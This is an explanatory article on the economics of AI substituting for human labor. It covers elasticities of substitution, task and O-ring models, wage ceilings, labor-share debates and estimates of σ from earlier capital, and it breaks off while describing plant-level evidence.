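# How well current AI substitutes for human labor: evidence from tasks, firms and the wider economy

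## What it means for AI to substitute for labor

AI substitutes for labor when a business uses it to do work that people would otherwise do for pay. Businesses already buy AI services to write software, answer customers and review documents. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to describe how easily AI can replace people. It measures how strongly buyers shift from one input to another when their relative price changes. If σ is low, producers still need people however cheap AI becomes, but if it is very high, a small price advantage moves almost all the work to AI. Economists disagree about the value of σ for AI, partly because existing estimates describe how traditional capital substitutes for labor, as *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) notes in a model of developing economies.

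### Production functions and the elasticity of substitution

A production function is a formula for the output that a firm, or a whole economy, can get from given amounts of its inputs. For example, a firm might review contracts using L hours of human labor and A units of AI services. The chips, software, trained models and data that deliver those services are AI capital. The firm pays a wage w per hour of labor and a price p per unit of AI services, and the number of contracts it reviews is Y = F(A, L). Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output.

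Many combinations of A and L yield the same number of contracts. The elasticity of substitution describes how the firm moves among them when prices change:

σ = (percentage change in A/L) ÷ (percentage change in w/p), at constant output.

If σ is 2, for example, a 1% fall in the price of AI relative to the wage leads the firm to raise its ratio of AI to labor by 2%.

In principle σ can differ from one combination of inputs to the next. Most models avoid that complication by using a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, in which σ is the same everywhere. With AI and labor as the inputs it reads

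Y = [aA^ρ + bL^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

The weights a and b reflect how useful each input is, and ρ is only a convenient way to write σ in the formula. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of growth models, covers the range of cases.

- **σ = 0.** The inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. If every contract needs one AI reading and one hour of a lawyer's checking, cheaper AI lowers the firm's bill and leaves the mix as it was.
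- **σ between 0 and 1.** The firm shifts toward AI as it gets cheaper, but by a smaller percentage than the price falls, so AI's share of spending shrinks. Economists call such inputs gross complements.
- **σ = 1.** The shift exactly offsets the price change, and spending shares stay put. The CES formula then becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = A^a L^(1−a).
- **σ above 1.** The shift outweighs the price change and AI's share of spending grows. The inputs are gross substitutes.
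- **σ infinite.** Output is a plain sum, aA + bL. Each input can replace the other at a fixed rate however much of it the firm already uses, which makes them perfect substitutes.

Trammell and Korinek use household spending to illustrate σ below 1 and σ above 1. Food and other goods are poor substitutes, so people spent a smaller share of their income on food as it became plentiful. Factory goods are good substitutes for handmade goods, so people spent a larger share of their income on them once the Industrial Revolution made them abundant.

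Economists who write that AI "complements" workers may mean that the two are gross complements or, more loosely, that each makes the other more productive. Gross complements still replace each other to some extent, because at any σ above zero, cheaper AI reduces the hours of labor that go into each contract. In a two-input CES function, AI and labor make each other more productive at every finite σ, even when they are gross substitutes.

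### How spending responds to a cheaper AI

The link between σ and spending follows from the way a firm keeps its costs down. It adjusts its inputs until the last dollar spent on AI adds as much output as the last dollar spent on labor. In the CES function, the extra output from one more unit of AI, relative to that from one more hour of labor, is (a/b)(L/A)^(1/σ). The firm brings this ratio into line with the price ratio p/w, which gives

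A/L = (a/b)^σ × (w/p)^σ.

Multiplying both sides by p/w turns quantities into spending:

(spending on AI) ÷ (spending on wages) = (a/b)^σ × (w/p)^(σ − 1).

The ratio of AI spending to wages is thus proportional to the relative price of labor, w/p, raised to the power σ − 1. When AI gets cheaper, the firm uses more of it, which accounts for the σ in the exponent, but pays less for each unit, which accounts for the −1.

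Suppose the firm spends 10% of its total on AI and 90% on wages, and the price of AI relative to the wage then halves. The ratio of AI spending to wages starts at 10/90, or 0.111, and is multiplied by 2^(σ − 1).

| σ | AI used per hour of labor | AI's share of spending | Wages' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 5% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 7% | 93% |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 10% | 90% |
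| 2 | 4 times as much | 18% | 82% |
| 10 | 1,024 times as much | 98% | 2% |

A σ of 10 is near-perfect substitution. Even a 10% fall in AI's relative price would then raise its share of the firm's spending from 10% to 22%. At lower values of σ, the share depends heavily on how far the price eventually falls. If the price halves ten times, a roughly thousandfold fall, AI's share would be 99% at σ = 2 and about a third of 1% at σ = 0.5.

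The price p in this rule is the price of a given amount of work, so a new model that does twice as much for the same money halves p. A model that can do things no earlier model could do changes the weights a and b instead. Both kinds of improvement can raise spending on AI, so we can't infer a high σ from rising spending alone.

The last column of the table shows the firm's labor share, the part of income or output that workers receive as wages and benefits. In a whole economy, the owners of buildings, land and ordinary machines also receive a part, but the same reasoning applies. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which includes both AI capital and ordinary capital, more AI also lowers the labor share if σ is above 1 and raises it if σ is below 1.

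The average hourly wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labor share, so wages can rise while the share falls if output per hour grows fast enough. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, more AI reduces the wage only when σ exceeds about 3. When σ is between 1 and 3, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of output. The exact threshold depends on that model's assumptions, but wages and the labor share can move in opposite directions more generally. Autor and Kausik (2026) prove in *Resolving the automation paradox* that in a competitive economy with constant returns, wages are highest at a particular labor share. If the actual share is above that level, further automation lowers the share and raises pay.

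### Perfect substitutes and the ceiling on wages

Now suppose AI does the contract review as well as a person does, so the firm cares only about cost. Let c be the cost of the AI services that do as much as one hour of human work. The firm hires only people if the wage is below c and buys only AI if the wage is above c. It uses both only when the wage equals c. Anyone who stays in the task can therefore earn no more than c, whatever the work paid before.

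Trammell and Korinek point out that even if machines were perfect substitutes for workers, firms might not buy them because they cost more than the wage. Firms would switch once the machines' price fell below the wage, so a great deal can change while σ, the elasticity of substitution, stays the same.

The wage ceiling is above zero because every running copy of an AI agent occupies chips and uses electricity, even though the software costs almost nothing to copy. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, writes the ceiling as λ × k × r, where r is the hourly rent of a chip, k is the number of chip-hours behind one hour of an agent's work, and λ is the number of agent-hours that match one human hour. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and an agent uses one chip-hour per hour and is as productive as a person, the ceiling is $2 an hour. Under Zhu's assumptions, the ceiling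 ranges from $1 to $10 an hour for the most capable models and from 5 to 20 cents for a small model that suffices for simple sorting or summarizing.

Zhu's figures are illustrations at 2024–2025 prices, and they are only as reliable as their inputs. The range for λ is an assumption. The productivity studies cited to support it measured people working with AI, which is a poor guide to what AI does alone. The ceiling also applies only to tasks in which AI is a perfect substitute, and a worker who reaches it can move to other tasks.

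How the ceiling on wages changes over time depends on what stays scarce. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. Wages settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to replicate each worker's skill. They stay above zero because computers doing a person's job cannot do something else at the same time. Restrepo concludes that the average wage would be higher than before such AI existed, but labor's share of income would shrink toward zero, because total computing power keeps growing while the amount needed to replicate all workers' skills does not.

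In one of the bleaker cases Trammell and Korinek describe, machines can serve as either equipment or workers, technology makes them ever more productive in both roles, and the supply of land is fixed. As the machine workforce grows, the human wage falls to zero. If technology improves only the equipment, the wage stagnates instead. Perfect substitution caps human pay in all these models, at a level that depends on their other assumptions.

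Most jobs combine many tasks, and σ can be different within tasks than across them. AI may easily replace people within a task (a high within-task elasticity) even though the output of one task is a poor replacement for the output of another (a low across-task elasticity). *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, assumes that AI and people are perfect substitutes within tasks, with a σ of 0.5 across tasks.

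### Capability, switching and employment

Public discussion often conflates three questions that need separate answers: whether AI can do a task, how readily buyers switch to it, and whether employment falls.

Tests can establish what AI is capable of. For whole occupations, researchers often approximate capability with exposure, an estimate of how much an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. Court reporters rank among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, but *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), a report from the AI company OpenAI, notes that most jurisdictions legally require a person to certify each transcript. A buyer who needs a certified transcript there still needs a person, however good the AI is.

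Cost can keep buyers from adopting AI as much as law can. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE) describes research on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. The research found that the tasks where computer vision would be worth paying for account for less than 4% of US labor pay. Measuring exposure alone would not have revealed this. The figure covers one technology at one set of prices, so it does not carry over to today's language models.

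Suppose buyers do switch. Each contract then takes fewer hours of labor, but the firm may sell more contracts. How many more depends on the price elasticity of demand, η, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Cheaper AI therefore affects employment in two ways: the substitution effect reduces the labor in each unit of output, while the output effect, also called the scale effect, increases the number of units.

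The size of the output effect follows from costs. Oreopoulos (2004), in *Labor Economics Notes for 14.661*, explains that in a competitive market a change in the price of an input moves the price of the product in proportion to that input's share of costs. If AI makes up 10% of costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the reviewed contract becomes 1% cheaper, and sales rise by η percent. The formula for both effects together, which Angrist (2024), in *Labor Demand*, gives for any two inputs, becomes in this case

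percentage change in labor = (AI's share of costs) × (η − σ) × (percentage fall in the price of AI).

Jobs increase only if η, which measures how strongly customers respond to a cheaper product, is larger than σ, which measures how strongly the firm responds to cheaper AI. This rule holds for small price changes at a given wage. If σ is 2 and η is 3, labor per contract falls by 2%, sales rise by 3%, and employment grows by about 1%. If η is 1 instead, employment shrinks by about 1%.

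Under this condition, growing demand is unlikely to offset the substitution of AI for labor when σ is high. A σ of 10 requires an η above 10, and few products have an η close to that. If AI and labor are perfect substitutes, no finite η is enough once AI is the cheaper input.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses a simpler model in which technology raises each worker's output rather than entering as a separate input. If workers become 10% more productive, the labor needed for each unit and the unit's price both fall by about a tenth, so employment grows if η is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. In American cotton textiles, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, and employment grew rapidly. Later, people had most of the cloth they wanted, and further price cuts added few sales. The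 number of production workers in the broadwoven textile industry fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of foreign competition.

Software may be in the earlier phase now. AI tools let a developer produce more, so a given amount of software takes less human labor. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, calculates that US software output per developer grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 through 2025, up from 3.9% a year over the two decades before. Total output grew faster still, at about 9.3% a year, so employment rose while labor per unit of output fell. The country gained more than 400,000 developers after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It is unclear how many of those jobs are due to AI, because the productivity series is short and software output had been growing faster than productivity for decades before ChatGPT.

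Not every developer shared in the growth. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported that US software job listings rose 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment among young developers fell 20%.

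## Task models: replacing people in a task and in the economy

The contract-review firm in the previous section did one kind of work, so a single σ described it. A whole economy does thousands of kinds, and AI may take over some of them completely and others not at all. Economists represent this with task models, which split production into tasks that either people or machines perform. Joseph Zeira began this work in 1998, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built on it from 2018. In these models, AI can replace people perfectly in one task after another and still be a poor substitute for labor as a whole.

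### How a task model works

Reviewing a contract for a client involves reading it, comparing its clauses with the client's usual terms, deciding which risks to accept and persuading the other side to make changes. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) sets out a version of the model in which people can do every task and machines can do only some. In the tasks machines can do, they are perfect substitutes for people, so the within-task elasticity is infinite.

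Task models treat people and AI as perfect substitutes within a task, so a firm gives each task to whichever does it more cheaply, even if that one is slower. A lawyer who costs $60 an hour and makes six contract comparisons an hour costs $10 per comparison, while an AI system that costs $2 an hour and makes only four costs 50 cents per comparison. As AI gets cheaper or better, firms give it more tasks. If AI improves gradually, the switch itself saves almost nothing, because the firm switches when the two costs are equal. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, conclude that the gain comes afterwards, as machines improve at the task faster than people do.

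The rule that a task goes to whoever can do it more cheaply can fail when tasks follow on from one another. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models AI that can carry out a run of steps without a person in between. It may then be worthwhile to leave AI a step that a person would do better, because giving that step to a person would break the run.

The finished tasks combine into output, Y. How much a shortage of one task holds back the total depends on the across-task elasticity, written ε here to keep it apart from σ, the elasticity between AI and labor. If all tasks matter equally and y is the output of each,

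Y = [average of y^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1)).

When ε is 0.5, the exponent (ε−1)/ε equals −1, so 1/Y is the average of 1/y. Average speed over a route follows the same formula. A driver who could cover half the route in no time would only double the average speed, because the other half would take as long as before. Tasks that still need people limit output in the same way, and economists call them bottleneck tasks or weak links.

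These models usually assume a fixed list of tasks, although new technology has often created new kinds of work. Korinek and Suh defend the assumption by defining tasks very narrowly. Prompt engineering, for example, is a new job, but it consists of setting a goal, writing, reading and judging the result, which people were already doing. If new jobs only combine existing tasks in this way, an AI that can do all of those tasks can do the new jobs as well.

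### Why the economy-wide elasticity can stay low

Suppose AI does a share β of the tasks and people do the rest. Firms spread A units of AI services and L hours of labor evenly, so each AI task gets A/β and each human task gets L/(1−β). If every unit is equally productive and ε is 0.5, the formula for output becomes

1/Y = β²/A + (1−β)²/L.

This is the CES function from the previous section, with a σ of 0.5 and weights of β² and (1−β)². Although AI replaces people perfectly within its tasks, the elasticity between AI and labor in the whole economy equals the across-task elasticity. This is because no people are left in the tasks that AI does, so more AI can only increase the output of those tasks, which is a poor replacement for the output of the others. The same reasoning holds for other values of ε.

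The two elasticities are equal only while the set of automated tasks stays the same. Jones and Tonetti show that if cheaper AI also takes over new tasks, σ is larger than ε. Estimates of σ from past data, which mostly lie below 1, therefore put an upper limit on ε.

Labor must also be scarce enough that nobody works in a task AI could do. According to Korinek and Suh, this stops being true once β reaches A/(A + L), which is about 99% with 100 units of AI for each unit of labor. Beyond that point, there are too few human-only tasks to employ everyone at a wage above the cost of a machine, so some people go back to tasks that machines can do, and the wage falls to the machine's cost. AI and labor are then perfect substitutes at the margin in the whole economy, however low ε is.

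### From half the tasks to all of them

An economy with one unit of labor, an ε of 0.5 and no AI has an output of 1. If AI becomes free in a share β of the tasks, all labor moves to the remaining tasks. The term β²/A disappears and output is 1/(1−β)², which is 4 when β is 0.5 and 100 when β is 0.9. Because AI is free, labor still receives all the income. Once AI can do the last task too, output has no limit and labor's share of income drops from 100% to zero.

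The last three columns of the table repeat the calculation with a limited supply of 100 units of AI, each as productive as one unit of labor.

| Share of tasks automated (β) | Output, free AI | Labor share, free AI | Output, 100 units of AI | Labor share, 100 units of AI | Wage, 100 units of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100% | 4.0 | 99% | 3.9 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 100% | 21.6 | 86% | 18.6 |
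| 0.9 | 100 | 100% | 55.2 | 55% | 30.5 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 100% | 86.8 | 22% | 18.8 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 100% | 101 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 1 | no limit | 0% | 101 | 1% | 1 |

Much of the gain comes from people changing tasks. If everyone whose task AI took over stayed idle, output with free AI would be only 1/(1−β), or 2 at β = 0.5 and 10 at β = 0.9. Workers would still receive all the income, but at β = 0.9 a tenth of them would earn 100 each and the rest nothing. *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI automation, also treats how fast people change tasks as something that could matter for the economy. The faster people move to the remaining tasks, the less those tasks limit output.

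The labor share may therefore not fall before full automation. With free AI, it is 100% whether people do every task or only one in a hundred. With a limited supply of AI, the share does fall beforehand, but most of the fall comes late, and the wage keeps rising until about 90% of tasks are automated. The change is more abrupt in an example from Korinek and Suh, with ten units of capital per unit of labor and an ε of 0.2. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks and soon afterwards drop by about 85%.

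How early the share falls depends on whether the supply of machines keeps up with the number of tasks they can do. Automating another task raises capital's share of income, while better machines in tasks already automated lower it when ε is below 1. The two effects can cancel out for decades. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of automated tasks in US private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 72% in 2000, yet capital's share of income barely moved, from 35% to 33%. By 2023, 81% of tasks were automated and capital's share had risen to 42%.

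Average pay among people with jobs can mislead in a similar way. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models a job as staying with a person as long as at least one of its core tasks needs a person. Near full automation, total labor income and the number of these jobs can shrink at the same rate, so average pay in the remaining jobs does not have to collapse.

### Weak links and the pace of growth

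Jones and Tonetti use a task model to ask how much of past growth came from automation and what AI might add. They set ε at 0.3, partly because most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor are below 1. They also cite spending on computers, which has followed the pattern a low elasticity would produce. Computing power has become vastly cheaper and more plentiful, but the share of US private business income that goes to computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

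A low ε limits what even perfect AI can add if it covers only some tasks. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive in tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(ε/(1−ε)).

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would add about 2% to output if ε is 0.5, and less if ε is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work that a person could do remotely at a third of GDP. Making that work infinitely productive would raise output by 18% at an ε of 0.3, 50% at 0.5 and 238% at 0.75. The result depends heavily on ε, which nobody has measured for AI. The formula also leaves out what people could produce in other work once AI frees them. At an ε of 0.5 it gives 1/(1−s), the same as the smaller gain in the worked example, where those people stayed idle.

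Over time AI takes over more tasks and also speeds up the research that makes machines better. Jones and Tonetti simulate this feedback. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in US private business generally, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Such tasks might include teaching kindergarten and caring for a confused dementia patient at night. If even a few tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them. In the slower simulation, the paths with and without permanent human tasks are indistinguishable for 75 years, so economists could not tell from growth figures during that time which path the economy is on.

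The historical part of the study also assumes that, on average, tasks in which labor is expensive are automated first. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard, such as complex calculation, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks machines took over in each decade, and they assume those estimates are accurate. On that basis, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people in US private business. If the true automation rate was half the estimated rate, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points.

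Critics mostly object to the timing. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a talk by Jones in which growth reached 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, believing that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the wider disagreement largely to the weight economists give to bottlenecks. A low ε is compatible with very fast growth if AI soon learns the remaining tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise says that growth accelerates only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. The dispute is then about how quickly that happens, which ε alone does not determine.

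A low ε also does not guarantee labor's income in the long run. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model machines that improve as the economy produces more data. They find that if machine productivity in every task can grow without limit, the economy approaches full automation even when tasks are gross complements, and capital ends up with all the income. Labor's share of tasks shrinks more and more slowly as this happens. Complementary tasks protect labor only if AI cannot do some of them, or can do them only at too high a cost.

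### O-ring automation

Weak-link models are based on how much of each task gets done, whereas O-ring models are based on how well it gets done. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production as a chain in which one bad step ruins the product, and named the idea after the O-ring seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes David Autor's explanation that when machines make some steps more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable, because there is more to lose if they go wrong.

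In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. Output is the product of the tasks' qualities. When a machine takes over a task, it works at a given quality, and the worker spends the time saved on the remaining tasks.

For example, suppose a worker divides eight hours equally among four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. Output is then 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine takes over one task at a quality of 2, matching the worker, the worker can spend 2.67 hours on each of the other three, and output rises to about 38. Even a machine half as good would raise output slightly, to 19. An analyst who compared only the quality of the machine's work with that of the worker's would see no reason to buy either machine.

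The value of automating one task depends on which others the firm automates. Gans and Goldfarb find that a firm may have to adopt several machines together to benefit, so adoption can jump even when the machines improve gradually. They also find that labor income can rise under partial automation, because better work on the automated tasks raises the value of the bottleneck tasks that workers still do. Exposure scores that simply add up an occupation's automatable tasks would then overstate how many workers AI displaces.

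These results hold only if the worker has tasks left and can use the saved time to do them better. Someone whose remaining task is to press a button gains nothing from an extra hour. Marginal Revolution's blog post *O-Ring Automation* (2026) takes the paper as a sign that labor's share is unlikely to collapse. That goes further than the paper's finding about labor income, which concerns partial automation. In the example, a machine that did all four tasks at a quality of 2 would produce only 16, so a firm would want to keep the worker.

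A machine that did all four tasks at a quality of 4 would produce 256. If the machine did three tasks and the worker spent all eight hours on the fourth, output would be 512, so the firm would still keep the worker. Once a machine could do the fourth task at a quality above 8, the firm would have no reason to keep the worker.

### When labor stops being a bottleneck

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation would make estimates of σ from earlier machines irrelevant. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich accumulate capital faster than everyone else. This claim requires capital's share of income to rise as capital accumulates, which happens only if σ is above 1. Trammell and Patel agree with economists who think σ has been below 1. In their view, a worker can use only so much equipment (a third hammer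 is of little use to someone with two hands), so extra capital has earned less and less while making workers more valuable.

Robots that can use the hammers remove this limit. Extra capital then stays useful as it accumulates, σ rises above 1, and the share of income going to capital's owners approaches 100%. In the terms of the task model, the old estimates describe an economy in which β is below 1 and people do the bottleneck tasks, so they are not evidence about what happens once the last bottleneck is gone. The conclusion follows if AI and robots do remove that bottleneck, which Trammell and Patel mostly assume. They define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, and even earn high wages, but production would not need them.

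Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could make substitution easy and push capital's share to 70% or 80%. But Albrecht argues that labor's share would fall to zero only if substitution were perfect everywhere, or if σ were above 1 and capital grew without limit. For capital to keep growing, the return on new capital must always exceed the return savers demand plus the rate at which machines lose value. Savers might demand 3% to 5% a year, and hardware could lose 30% of its value a year because the rapid progress that makes AI a good substitute also makes last year's AI obsolete. New capital would then have to earn about 33% a year, however much capital already existed. If the return fell below that, accumulation would stop and labor would keep some share.

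Albrecht's point about obsolescence is a real obstacle to unlimited growth, though its size is uncertain. Machines become obsolete because newer ones do more for the same money, so each dollar of savings also buys more machine work. In the worked example, an hour of work adds as much output after full automation as it did before there was any AI, which contradicts Albrecht's claim about the first route, that perfect substitution makes labor worthless however much capital exists. Labor's share is tiny in the example because there are 100 units of AI for each unit of labor. A very small share therefore requires plenty of capital but not an infinite amount, and the dispute depends on whether returns stay high enough for that much to be built.

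### Whether people will keep paying for people

The technology writer Ben Thompson doubts the premise about demand. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he follows the logic of Trammell and Patel's argument but is skeptical that the outcome will be a problem. The reason, according to Stratechery's *AI Power, Now and in 100 Years*, is that as long as people exist, they will want other people and will build economies around that. If buyers insist on a human teacher or musician, then by definition no machine can do the task, and β never reaches 1. Korinek and Suh consider a related case, in which society reserves jobs such as priest and judge for people. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages can keep growing even after machines are able to do everything.

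Trammell examined this objection in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organization Forethought, and first made it stronger. Suppose a person's satisfaction from K units of machine-made goods and L units of human-made ones is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods only one, so the taste for human work is mild. But the supply of human work is fixed, while machine-made goods become so plentiful that one more adds almost no satisfaction. With L at 1, people spend 9% of their income on human work when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Labor's share rises toward 100% even though machines can meet nearly every need.

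Trammell nevertheless expects the share to fall, for reasons the formula leaves out. Natural beaches and minerals stay scarce too, as human work does, and mining alone is 1.2% of US GDP, twice the wage bill of arts, entertainment and recreation. Some machine-made goods, such as weapons, keep their value however many there are, because buyers want more than their rivals have. Enjoying human work also takes time, so someone who prefers a driverless taxi would not take one with a driver even if the ride were free.

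The formula also assumes a fixed list of machine-made goods, and this assumption matters most for the disagreement with Thompson. New goods can keep people spending on what machines make, even after they have enough of the existing goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend all their money on singers, because the economist couldn't have foreseen cars and smartphones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of US soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today as other companies invented alternatives. Trammell also cites research by Joachim Hubmer showing that richer US households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labor-intensive goods. Labor's share of income still fell as the country grew richer, because new technology kept creating uses for capital.

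The analogy with soda is weaker for goods and services that appeal to people only because a human provides them. Trammell grants that inventions may never displace these, and gives the example of chess. People spend more to watch humans play than to watch programs, although the programs play far better.

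## Estimates of the elasticity from earlier machines and software

Economists have spent about sixty years estimating σ for traditional capital, the buildings, machines and software that firms use alongside labor. Most estimates are below 1, which would make capital and labor gross complements, but a few influential ones are above 1. The estimates vary widely because researchers can't observe σ directly. They infer it from changes in the mix of inputs, and firms also change that mix for reasons other than prices.

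### Why prices and quantities are not enough

Suppose wages, w, double relative to r, the rent on a machine, and firms end up using twice as many machines per hour of labor. In the CES function, the ratio of machines to labor is (a/b)^σ × (w/r)^σ, where a/b reflects how useful machines are relative to labor. The σ implied by these figures therefore depends on how a/b changed. If a/b stayed the same, σ is 1. If machines became able to do more and a/b doubled, σ is 0.5. If a/b fell by 29%, σ is 2.

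Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* (1978) that this problem is general. Whatever value of σ a researcher picks, some path of technology makes it consistent with the history of output, inputs and prices. Economists call a change in a/b biased technical change, because it raises demand for one input relative to the other at unchanged prices. Automation is an example, because in the task model the weights change whenever machines take over another task. To estimate σ, researchers must therefore either find price changes unrelated to this bias or assume something about how the bias behaved.

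Estimates of σ can depend heavily on what is assumed about biased technical change. Raval (2019), in *What's Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century's Model?*, estimates σ for US manufacturing from 1970 to 2010 under three assumptions. The estimate is 1.9 with no biased technical change, 0.56 if the bias grows at a constant rate, and 0.69 if that rate can vary. The lower estimates are much less precise. With a constant rate of bias, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 1.07, because little variation in prices is left once the long-run trend is removed.

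Assuming that technical change is unbiased is hard to justify. Del Río and Rebelo, in *OECD labour share trends*, find that the efficiency of capital fell in the vast majority of 29 OECD countries while the efficiency of labor rose. Another approach is to estimate the production function together with the equations that describe how firms choose their inputs. In *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* (2010), León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman test this on simulated data, for which they know the true σ, and report that joint estimation works better than using a single equation.

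### What was at stake in the dispute over Piketty

Piketty predicts that capital's share of income will rise, which requires a σ above 1. He bases this on a model in which the ratio of capital to annual output settles at the savings rate divided by the growth rate. If people save 12% of income and growth slows from 3% to 1% a year, capital rises from 4 to 12 times annual output. Each unit of capital then earns less, and σ determines how much less.

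With unchanged technology, capital's share of income in this model is proportional to

(capital ÷ output)^((σ−1)/σ).

If capital's share of income starts at 30% and the ratio of capital to output triples, the share rises to 43% when the elasticity σ is 1.5 and falls to 10% when σ is 0.5.

Piketty estimated σ at 1.3 to 1.6 because capital's share and the ratio of capital to output had moved together in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, falling between 1910 and 1950 and rising between 1980 and 2010. Raval gets 1.34 from a regression on the same countries. This method attributes the changes in capital's share to the amount of capital, so it works only if changes in technology were unrelated to that amount.

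Piketty also measured capital at market value, so a rise in house prices counts as more capital even if no new houses are built. When Raval excludes capital gains, the ratio of capital to output no longer follows the fall and rise in any of the four countries.

Piketty's figures are based on output after depreciation. They correspond to a σ of 1.7 to 2.1 when output is measured before depreciation, as is more common. Raval compares this range with 44 estimates from a 2008 survey by Robert Chirinko, another survey and several later papers. The median estimate is 0.54, and only a few are above 1.

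The dispute also affects the case for Piketty's main proposal, a global tax on wealth. If σ is below 1, a tax that discourages investment makes capital scarcer and raises its share of income, the opposite of what Piketty intended. But a low σ also reduces the welfare loss from the tax, because firms are less able to avoid it by using less capital. Raval cites a calculation in which this loss is about two-thirds smaller at a σ of 0.6 than at 2.

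### Comparing countries

*The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2013) compares trends across 59 countries with at least 15 years of data between 1975 and 2012. The labor share fell more where the price of investment goods, such as machines and buildings, fell faster relative to consumer prices. The size of this relationship implies a σ of about 1.25.

This design uses only differences between countries, so a worldwide fall in both the labor share and investment prices cannot produce the result. It also uses long-run trends, so firms have had time to adjust.

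The estimate is still biased if technology favored capital more in the countries where investment goods became cheaper faster. Karabarbounis and Neiman calculate that their estimate of σ would be too high by less than 0.05 if such technology followed the same pattern across countries as overall productivity. Allowing for changes in firms' profit margins also barely affects the estimate. They also point out that time-series methods gave much lower estimates than the true σ in the simulations by León-Ledesma and co-authors when the true σ was above 1. Low estimates from a single country's history are therefore weak evidence against a high σ.

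But the result depends on how the labor share is measured. Karabarbounis and Neiman prefer to measure it in the corporate sector, where they do not have to guess how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work. When they use the labor share of the whole economy, the relationship is no longer statistically significant.

The estimated elasticity, σ, is also sensitive to how researchers measure the cost of capital. Karabarbounis and Neiman use the purchase price of investment goods as a proxy for the rent on capital, which also depends on interest rates. Glover and Short (2019) reexamine the same data in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?* and attribute part of the high estimate to using purchase prices alone. Their own estimates of σ are near or below 1.

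Raval also objects that most countries import almost all their capital goods, so these may have become cheaper because trade barriers fell. Freer trade can also reduce the labor share in other ways, for example by moving labor-intensive production abroad. The cross-country evidence for a σ above 1 is therefore fragile, even though the design deals with some weaknesses of time-series estimates.

### From single plants to the whole economy

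In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2020) compare US manufacturing plants in places with different wages, using the US Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants every five years. Plants across the country pay roughly the same for machines but different wages, so their spending on capital relative to labor shows how strongly they respond to the price of labor. Comparing plants at one point in time requires no assumption about how technology changed.

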